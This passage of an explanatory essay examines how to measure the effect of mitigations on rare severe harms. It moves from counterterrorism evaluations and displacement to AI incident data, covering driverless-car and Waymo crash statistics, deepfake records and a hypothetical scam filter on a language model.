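The frequency of tail events was also fairly steady. They occurred every 6.9 days on average from 1977 to 1997 and every 5.3 days from 1998 to 2006, a small difference compared with the variation within each period. But Clauset and colleagues chose a new threshold for each two-year window, and the thresholds rose in later years. If attacks above the higher thresholds were as frequent as attacks above the earlier, lower ones, recorded attacks above any fixed severity must have become more common.

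An index that "hardly moved" is also compatible with a fairly large underlying change. At one tail event every 6.9 days, a two-year period contains about 106 tail events. With that many, the formula given earlier for comparing two indices gives 80% power only if the index changes by a factor of about 1.5.

We can't tell from the stability of the global distribution whether counterterrorism worked or failed. A policy that prevented half of the attacks of every size would leave the index unchanged. The distribution also pools the whole world, and only 11% of the attacks with casualties happened in OECD countries, so halving the number there would have cut the world total by about 6%. As with wars, changes in different regions could also have cancelled out. And explosives may have become more destructive over the period, in which case a stable tail might even be a success.

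### Foiled plots

Records of severity also leave out the harm that attackers planned but failed to cause. In December 1994, hijackers seized an Air France plane in Algiers and planned to crash it into a crowded part of Paris. French commandos stormed it during a stop in Marseille and killed the four hijackers. The incident was fairly small by number of deaths, but the plan could have made it one of the deadliest attacks in the record. Sandler writes that the hijackers of a Pan American plane in Karachi in 1986 similarly intended to crash it into an Israeli city.

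If security services are especially good at stopping large plots, perhaps because these involve more people and preparation, the severity distribution of recorded attacks has a thinner tail than that of attempted attacks. Better prevention of large plots would then appear as a higher tail index. But a low death toll can also result from luck. Sandler believes that the 1993 World Trade Center bomb could have killed more people than the September 11 attacks if the bombers had placed it slightly differently.

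### What reviews of the evidence conclude

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven with at least moderately rigorous evaluations. They concluded that metal detectors reduced hijackings but may have led attackers to switch to other methods. They also found that harsher punishment for hijackers had no discernible effect and that military retaliation increased attacks in the short run.

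They also concluded that fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats did not appear to reduce attacks on these targets, whereas Sandler reports that attacks on US diplomatic targets fell by more than half. The findings may differ because the studies measured different outcomes. If attackers waited outside the embassy instead, a measure that includes attacks on diplomats in the street would not show the benefit of a stronger embassy wall.

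Many more evaluations existed by 2015, but van Um and Pisoiu argued in *Dealing with uncertainty* that these had created an "illusion of knowledge". Most covered Israel, Britain or the United States, and they often disagreed because they measured success differently. For instance, supporters of drone strikes counted the militants killed, while critics pointed to civilian deaths and new recruits. Van Um and Pisoiu proposed separating a policy's *output* (such as a law that allows the government to freeze assets) from its *outcome* (the assets frozen) and its *impact* (any reduction in terrorism). Of these, a severity distribution provides evidence only about impact.

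A 2010 study by Wilner found that after targeted killings of Taliban leaders in Afghanistan, overall violence increased but suicide bombings fell by more than 30%. Whether the killings appear to have worked therefore depends on whether we count all attacks equally or give more weight to sophisticated ones such as suicide bombings. Van Um and Pisoiu object that Wilner ignored other policies in force at the same time, so the killings may not explain either change.

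Newer reviews have not filled the gap. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* (Sydes, Hine and colleagues, 2023) mapped evaluations of police, courts and prisons and found significant gaps. *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions* (2025) reports that robust evaluations of these programmes are still missing. Valdebenito and Eisner (2025) have published a protocol for another review, which will combine study results statistically.

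### Ten targeted killings

Defensive measures, such as metal detectors, make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) contrasts them with proactive measures, such as capturing or killing terrorists. In principle, proactive measures are less likely to displace attacks because they reduce a group's capacity for every kind of attack. But they may anger the group's supporters and bring it new recruits.

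In *Assessing the Effectiveness of High-Profile Targeted Killings in the "War on Terror"*, Carson (2017) tested this with a quasi-experiment, which compares outcomes before and after an intervention that researchers did not assign at random. She examined ten US killings of al-Qaeda leaders, including Osama bin Laden, between 2002 and 2012, and 9,436 attacks by jihadist groups from 1994 to 2013. She modelled the monthly numbers of all attacks, fatal attacks and suicide attacks, allowing for US military spending, troop numbers and other drone strikes. For rarer kinds of attack, she also modelled the time until the next one.

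None of the ten killings significantly changed the total number of attacks. Four of them seemed to increase fatal attacks, with 17 more a month after bin Laden's death. But when Carson added a variable for the period after 11 September 2011, the tenth anniversary of 9/11, none of these increases remained significant, and the estimate for bin Laden's death fell almost to zero.

Because the added variable applies to every later month, it captures much more than an anniversary. Recorded attacks rose by 175% between 2011 and 2012, around the time the database changed how it collected data. Carson acknowledges that the change may explain part of the increase. The apparent backlash could have come from the new collection method, the growth of jihadist insurgencies or the killings, and these data can't separate their effects.

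The results for suicide attacks are also hard to interpret. After the anniversary adjustment, three killings still appeared to increase suicide attacks and one, of a leader called al-Umda, appeared to reduce them. In the models of time between attacks, al-Umda's death was associated with about half the rate of suicide attacks but about 2.6 times the rate of attacks that killed at least ten people. This could be displacement towards more severe attacks, but the United States killed another leader, al-Libi, six weeks later. The models assume that the effects of both killings lasted until the end of the data, so very little of the data can be used to separate them.

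Carson concluded that the killings had mostly negligible effects, but noted that attacks might have increased even more without them. Her study is most useful as an example of measuring several outcomes. If she had looked only at suicide attacks, al-Umda's killing would have seemed like a success.

### Checks for displacement and what they cost

The simplest check is to count likely substitutes as well as the attacks that the mitigation was meant to prevent. The additional attacks add random variation, which makes an effect harder to detect. For example, if hijackings fall from 16 to 5 a quarter and all attacks happen independently, about two quarters of data before the mitigation and two after it are enough to detect the fall with 80% power. If the analyst instead counts all terrorist attacks, of which there are 100 a quarter, detecting the effect takes about 12 quarters on each side when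 there is no displacement. If attackers replace half of the prevented hijackings with other attacks, it takes about 50 quarters, or more than 12 years, on each side.

Testing each substitute separately avoids some of this variation but creates more chances for false positives. An analyst who corrects for ten tests by requiring a P-value below 0.5% for each needs about 70% more data for the same power. It therefore helps to list a few likely substitutes in advance, based on what the attackers already know how to do.

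Analysts should also track attacks on neighbouring targets. In 1998 and 2000 there were no transnational terrorist attacks on US soil, but the State Department counted 111 and 200 attacks respectively on US interests worldwide, which a study of security within the United States would have missed.

Displacement also biases comparisons between places. Suppose attacks in a newly guarded city fall from 20 to 10, while attacks in a neighbouring city rise from 20 to 30 because the attackers moved. Difference-in-differences would suggest that the guards prevented two-thirds of attacks, although the total across both cities is still 40. Analysts can avoid this error by combining the two cities and comparing them with a similar place too far away for the attackers to reach. If that place also had 40 attacks in each period, the estimated effect is zero, with a 95% interval from a 46% reduction to an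 86% increase.

The period studied after a mitigation needs to be long enough for attackers to adapt. Sandler notes that terrorists eventually evaded metal detectors by replacing metal guns with plastic ones and hand grenades with bottles of flammable liquid. After a retaliatory raid, terrorists may bring forward planned attacks, then need time to rebuild their resources. A study that covers only the first few months would show a backlash, and one that starts a little later could make the lull look like success. Enders and Sandler found that the 1986 US raid on Libya and two tougher laws from 1984 together had no noticeable long-term effect.

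A longer period provides more incidents but also more time for unrelated changes. Fitting separate trends before and after the mitigation to account for these changes roughly doubles the standard error of the estimated jump when the mitigation begins, so the analyst needs about four times as much data to detect the same effect.

Records of failed attempts can help to show why successful attacks became rarer. If metal detectors only caught hijackers at the airport, the number of attempts would have stayed the same at first. The fall in attempts that Dugan, LaFree and Piquero found suggests that the detectors also deterred people. This matters for displacement because would-be hijackers who were deterred, unlike those in prison, could still switch to kidnapping.

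The number of known plots depends on how hard the police look for them. More surveillance can make attempts seem to increase, and officials may exaggerate how deadly a foiled plot would have been. Analysts can reduce the problem by counting only attempts that went far enough to be hard to miss, such as carrying a weapon to a checkpoint. But cutting the record from 40 attempts to 10 doubles the standard error of the logarithm of their rate.

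## Applying the method to AI incidents

Driverless cars have the best incident data of any AI system. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, so analysts have some data on both incidents and exposure. For chatbots, AI agents and deepfakes, analysts usually have only news reports and a rough guess at how much people use the technology.

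### Seventeen events in the history of driverless cars

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* looks for the effects of particular events on AI incidents. It uses 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, from July 2014 to February 2025. Reports appeared an average of 170 days after the incident, so the paper estimates how many recent incidents were still missing and raises the counts for the last six months. It then divides the incident counts by the miles that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

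Monthly mileage was available only from December 2020 to November 2024. In that period there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate declined over time, but not significantly (P = 0.27).

The true rate may have fallen faster, because the mileage figures look incomplete. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives figures for Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, that add up to about 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. That averages about 1.5 million a month, but the highest monthly total in the DMV series, for all companies together, is 1.05 million. The DMV reports cover test driving, so they probably leave out much of Waymo's commercial service, which would make the calculated rate for 2024 too high.

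The researchers also checked the database against the California DMV's mandatory collision reports. Monthly counts from the two records since January 2019 are weakly correlated (0.12). Shifting one series by up to six months raises the correlation to only 0.20, so slow reporting can't explain much of the difference. A changepoint search found five changes in the DMV record, only two of which also appeared in the database.

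The robotaxi company Cruise is the clearest example. It suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had six to eight collisions a month in the DMV record before the suspension and almost none afterward. Its incidents in the database rose slightly, however, because the suspension attracted news coverage. Anyone relying on the database would have concluded that taking the cars off the road made things worse.

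The researchers then tested 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations, company decisions and launches of new services. For each event, they compared the average monthly number of incidents in the six months before and after, and corrected the P-values for the number of tests. None of the events had a significant effect. The seven events with listed results all have an adjusted P-value of 0.705, although their estimated changes range from a fall of 1.17 standard deviations to a rise of 1.97. Identical values are normal because this kind of correction ranks the P-values and often gives neighbouring ones the same adjusted value.

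Only 6 of the 17 events had an effect in the direction the researchers expected, and 8 had the opposite effect.

| Expected effect | Incidents fell | Little change | Incidents rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer incidents (8 events) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| More incidents (9 events) | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The researchers suggest that companies respond to serious crashes so quickly that the six months afterwards include both the shock and the response. For instance, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, Uber suspended testing within days. The crash and the suspension count as two of the 17 events, but their before and after periods are the same, so their estimated effects are too.

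That explanation is plausible, but the small number of incidents is enough to explain the results on its own. There were 75 incidents in 128 months, or three to four every six months on average. If a regulation had immediately ended all incidents, there would typically have been four in the six months before it and none in the six months after. But four incidents would all fall in the first of two equal periods 6% of the time if the rate had not changed, so the test could not have detected even a perfect mitigation.

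The 17 tests also used the number of incidents, not their severity. In a separate analysis, the researchers weighted each incident by a severity rating and found a slight upward trend (P = 0.078). But the ratings appear to measure impact on society more than physical harm. None of the 75 incidents is rated "severe", not even the fatal Uber crash. The three rated "substantial", the next level down, include a complaint about how Tesla described its software.

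The researchers concluded that statistical analysis of the database isn't enough to track risk, and that experts should interpret the data. For example, they read the incident reports and identified Waymo's first crash in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its departure in 2023 as turning points. They say these mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

### Deepfakes and the problem of exposure

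The same researchers also analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so they measured exposure by the popularity of eight open-source deepfake programs on GitHub, where users can "star" software they like. They gave older stars less weight and adjusted for how often people searched for "deepfake" on Google. The adjusted risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

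This is much weaker evidence than the driverless-car data. Starring a program on GitHub shows that someone is interested in it, but not that they use it. One person can make thousands of deepfakes with a program they never starred, or use a commercial service that isn't on GitHub. There is also no equivalent of the DMV record to check the results against.

The choice of exposure measure can reverse the conclusion. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate in the record, but the risk adjusted for stars was close to its long-run average because stars had increased so much. If stars grew faster than actual use, the risk per use may have been at its highest. The paper does not resolve this question.

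They also tested 22 laws, company policies and international agreements. The best result was for TikTok's policy change in August 2020, which preceded a fall of 1.78 standard deviations (adjusted P = 0.002). They interpret this as evidence that rules work when a platform can enforce them. But the database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around that time, and the test compared the three months before the change with the three months after. Each period would have contained less than one incident on average, so the statistically significant effect could depend on one or two incidents. The researchers also acknowledge that their method gives a harmless demonstration video the same weight as a fraud costing millions of dollars.

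### Waymo's crashes by severity

Waymo's data set is far larger than any of these records. The company publishes its crashes and mileage, and by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It uses police records from the same cities to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, then compares its own crashes with that estimate. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

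The next table reconstructs the counts from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals treat the human crash rate as exactly known.

| Severity of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

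All three reductions are far too large to be due to chance. The reduction is also greater for serious crashes than for injury crashes in general, as expected from something that stops crashes from escalating. Among human drivers, 5.7% of injury crashes are serious. At that share, about 10 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, and the chance of three or fewer is below 1%.

Differences in reporting could explain part of that pattern. Waymo has to report any crash in which somebody claims to be injured, while people don't tell the police about roughly a third of injury crashes between human drivers. Waymo raises the human figure for all injuries to allow for this, but if the adjustment is too small, Waymo's record will contain more trivial injuries and so a lower share of serious ones. The serious category can also be incomplete, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until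 it obtains the police report. Waymo has only three serious crashes on record, so five more would lower the reduction from 95% to 86%, but that wouldn't change the conclusion.

The results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, and the chance of seeing none at that rate is about 15%.

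Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, have reached similar conclusions. Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 involving several companies' driverless cars, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of the incidents that qualified as crashes on public roads met or might have met that standard. They found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than human drivers', and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a reduction of 81% for injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

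Their approach avoids estimating unreported crashes but relies on subjective judgement. It will also be hard to continue. Teoh and colleagues think reading every description will be unsustainable as the fleets grow, and in June 2025 the federal government raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes. Someone who counted all reported crashes without knowing about the new rule could easily mistake the resulting drop for an improvement in safety.

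Critics also object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average vehicle and 90% fewer than the newest ones. That suggests giving people newer cars would not eliminate the difference, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with sober professional drivers.

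A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans attempted that comparison and put Waymo's rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes 50% above that of ride-hail drivers in New York. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that one incident makes up a third of the statistical case, which implies that there are only three. With three crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the ride-hail rate, so the comparison can't show which is safer. Waymo's comparison with average drivers doesn't have this problem, because the expected number of crashes there is 58.

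The conclusions also apply only to the conditions in which Waymo drives. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. None of Waymo's main cities gets much snow, and it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison.

### Deaths and the 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A lull becomes surprising once the old rate would have produced about three events, so the cars would need to drive

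$$\frac{\ln 20}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx275\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, and one person died, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. This crash belongs in the comparison because the Waymo and human figures both count every crash, whoever was at fault. Excluding such crashes from only one side would bias the result.

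Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for records that include failures. The distance needed rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to about 435 million with one and about 580 million with two. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, with a 21% chance of one or none. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

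The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo. It includes freeways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. The rate changes over time too. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better car design. A driverless car that only matches the 2013 rate may be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces.

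The remaining wait depends on the size of the effect. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they cause 20% fewer deaths. Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles in March 2026, according to Quartz, so it was adding about 50 million every three months. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. If Waymo reduces deaths by 80%, as it does injuries, 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that it is safer than the 2013 benchmark. It could reach that distance in under two years.

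The data therefore support a firm conclusion about injuries and airbag deployments, and a fairly firm one about serious injuries. They don't yet support a conclusion about deaths, and they provide even less evidence about disasters that kill many people at once, such as a software fault that affects thousands of cars on the same day. Waymo's crashes are mostly separate events, so even billions of ordinary miles might give no warning of such a fault.

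### Judging a single software update

Comparing Waymo with human drivers tests a whole system, including the sensors, the software, the remote staff who advise the cars, and a rule that the cars obey speed limits. The 82% reduction in injury crashes can't be credited to any one of these.

The types of crash give some clues about the cause. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% less common than expected, while rear-end crashes were only 48% less common. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* similarly describes a review of 78 recent injury or airbag crashes, many of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The reduction is therefore greatest in the crashes that depend most on the car's own driving, a pattern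 that quieter streets or incomplete records would not obviously produce.

Testing a particular mitigation, such as a software update, requires comparing Waymo with itself. This is much harder because its cars have only one serious-injury crash in about 90 million miles. To have a good chance of detecting that an update halved this rate, Waymo would need to drive 1.8 billion miles, enough to expect about 20 such crashes at the old rate. That would take about nine years at its recent pace. For injury crashes of any severity, the same test would take 30 million miles, or about two months.

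No version of the software stays in use for nine years. Waymo therefore pools all its versions, and notes that researchers do the same when they study technologies such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating Waymo's overall effect so far, but it assumes that miles driven by older versions are evidence about the current one. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among engineers, agrees with the safety researcher Phil Koopman that such assumptions are normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because evidence that would be inadequate even for a system that never changed must also be inadequate for one that does.

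### A safeguard on a general-purpose model

There is less exposure data for general-purpose models than for cars, and harm has more ways to move elsewhere. Suppose a company adds a filter to stop criminals from using its model to run large scams. It calls an incident severe if the victims lose at least $1 million. Because the filter looks for signs of organised fraud, the company predicts in writing that severe incidents per conversation will halve and that minor ones will change little. There are 400 incidents in the year before the filter, 12 of them severe, and 500 in the year after, 6 of them severe.

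The severe share fell from 3.0% to 1.2%, a reduction of 60%. If the 18 severe incidents were scattered at random among all 900, the chance of a difference at least this large in either direction would be about 9%, according to Fisher's exact test. For the interval, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac1{12}-\frac1{400}+\frac1{6}-\frac1{500}}\approx0.50,$$

so the 95% interval runs from an 85% reduction to a 6% increase.

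Fitting the tail would add almost nothing. With 12 severe incidents before the intervention and 6 after, the tail index would have to change about fourfold for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

The share is also the wrong quantity to rely on, because it depends on how many minor incidents people report. The next table shows the results under other assumptions. Each row after the second changes one assumption.

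| Comparison | Before | After | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe share of incidents | 3.0% | 1.2% | −60% | −85% to +6% |
| Severe incidents a year | 12 | 6 | −50% | −81% to +33% |
| Severe incidents per billion conversations, if use doubled from 1 billion | 12 | 3 | −75% | −91% to −33% |
| Severe incidents, after four late reports | 12 | 10 | −17% | −64% to +93% |
| Severe incidents on all companies' models | 32 | 31 | −3% | −41% to +59% |

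**Growth in use** can make the result look much stronger. If the number of conversations doubled, severe incidents per conversation fell by 75%, and the interval excludes zero. But the new users may be mostly office workers writing emails. If none of them would ever have run a scam, the relevant exposure hasn't grown, and the second row is the fairer comparison. If use had halved, the rate per conversation would be unchanged.

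**Reporting** affects the counts of both minor and severe incidents. Minor incidents rose from 388 to 494. If they rose only because reporting became easier, that explains the difference between the first two rows. Severe incidents can also be missing from the counts, especially recent ones. Victims of a large fraud may take months to discover it, and four late reports would shrink the reduction in severe incidents from 50% to 17%. The company should wait to compare the two years until incidents from both have had the same time to be reported.

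**A new model** creates a more basic problem. If the company replaced the model in the same month as it introduced the filter, these data can't separate the effects of the two changes. The figures could overstate the filter's effect if the new model refuses more scams by itself, or understate it if the new model is more useful to criminals. Some business customers may have kept the old model and received only the filter, and they would make a good comparison. But if they account for a tenth of use, they would have had only about one severe incident a year, which is too few to measure the filter's effect.

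**Displacement** could cancel the benefit entirely. Suppose that severe scams using other companies' models rose from 20 to 25 over the same period. If the filter drove those five extra scams elsewhere, it prevented only one severe scam overall. But if the company treated the other models as a comparison case, it would divide its own ratio, 6/12, by theirs, 25/20, and conclude that the filter had cut severe scams by 60%. Knowing who carried out the five extra scams would help the company choose between these calculations. If the police traced some of them to groups that the filter had blocked, for instance, that would be evidence of displacement.

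Waiting for more incidents would not solve these problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate when it has to estimate both rates, the company needs about 49 severe incidents before the filter and 24 after it. At 12 a year before and 6 a year after, that takes about four years on each side. The company would probably replace the model several times in that period.

The company observed half as many severe incidents, as it had hoped, but on this record the filter could have prevented anywhere from none to most of the severe incidents that would otherwise have occurred. That justifies keeping a filter that costs little to run and looking for better evidence, but it doesn't justify relaxing other protections.

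### Randomised and staggered rollouts

The company could have avoided several of these problems by choosing at random which accounts received the filter first. Growth in use, a new model and a change in the reporting rules would then have affected accounts with and without the filter alike. Withholding a safeguard on purpose may be hard to justify, but new features often reach customers in stages anyway. If the company had switched the filter on for one randomly chosen group each month, the groups still waiting would have served as the comparison.

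Severe incidents are still rare in a randomised trial. If the company filtered half of its accounts for a year and the filter halved the rate of severe incidents, it would expect three among the filtered accounts and six among the rest, which is too few for a useful test. It needs to measure something more common, such as apparent scam attempts. If its logs would normally contain 5,000 of these a month in each half, a 10% reduction would be clear within a month, as long as the attempts were mostly independent.

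Displacement can also occur inside the experiment. A scammer whose first account has the filter may open a second account without it. Attempts then fall in the filtered group and rise in the unfiltered group, which exaggerates the filter's benefit. Assigning whole countries, or all accounts that share a payment card, to the same group reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

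### Usage logs and near misses

Developers' logs can supply the exposure figures that public databases lack and reveal incidents that no outsider would notice. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 entries from the AI Incident Database and found that companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts had identified the rest. The paper notes that the database probably misses many incidents that companies detect and fix before they become public. A company that improves its monitoring could therefore have a better public record even if its model causes just as many problems.

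Logs have the opposite weakness. They show what people asked the model to do, but not whether anyone lost money, and they contain nothing from users who have moved to another model. Companies also usually find suspicious conversations with automatic classifiers, and a better classifier will find more of them. As with severity scores, the company should use the same version of the classifier on old and new logs.

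Counting near misses is a compromise between counting attempts and counting actual harm. An example is a scam in which the victim tried to send $2 million but the bank stopped the payment. As with nuclear accidents, analysts could weight each near miss by its estimated chance of becoming a severe incident.

The definition of a near miss must not depend on the mitigation. A scam filter that works turns would-be incidents into blocked attempts, and if the company counts these as near misses, the total will rise because the filter is working. A better measure is the number of scams that got past the filter but failed for some other reason, such as a bank becoming suspicious. Those should become rarer if the filter works.

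### What capability tests can add

The quickest evidence comes from tests in which researchers ask the model to help with a harmful task, with and without the safeguard. They can test thousands of cases in a day and include disasters that have never happened. Wang could fit severity slopes for 21 language models because the comparison had 10,000 test questions for each model. However, those slopes describe wrong answers, not harm to people.

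A lower score shows that a step towards harm became harder under the conditions of the test. Suppose that a filter reduces the chance of getting a convincing scam script from 80% to 20% per attempt. That looks like a large improvement, but a scammer who can make ten independent attempts still has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once:

$$1-(1-0.2)^{10}\approx0.89.$$

The number of scams may not fall even if the filter holds up under repeated attempts. Scammers might get the script from another model or write it themselves. The main obstacle to large scams may also have always been finding people to launder the money, not writing scripts. In that case, the filter could remove the model's help completely without reducing the number of victims.

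Small changes in a score can also matter more than they appear to. If an AI agent has to complete 20 steps in a row to carry out a fraud, and a safeguard lowers its success rate on each step from 99% to 95%, its chance of finishing drops from 82% to 36%. A test of single steps would show only a four-percentage-point difference. Whether the score overstates or understates the effect depends on how the steps combine, whether people can retry, and what they could use instead.

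Tests and incident records can support each other, as they do for driverless cars. Because deaths are too rare to compare directly, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This result alone shows that the software can handle crashes that humans cause, but not that it won't cause new kinds. It is more convincing alongside the road data, because serious-injury crashes have also fallen, and many of the same mistakes cause serious injuries and deaths. Kalra and Paddock recommended combining simulations with small pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as results come in. Similarly, the developer of a general-purpose model could use tests to predict how many scam attempts a filter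 should stop, introduce the filter in stages, and check the prediction against the logs before relying on the filter to prevent rare, very large scams.
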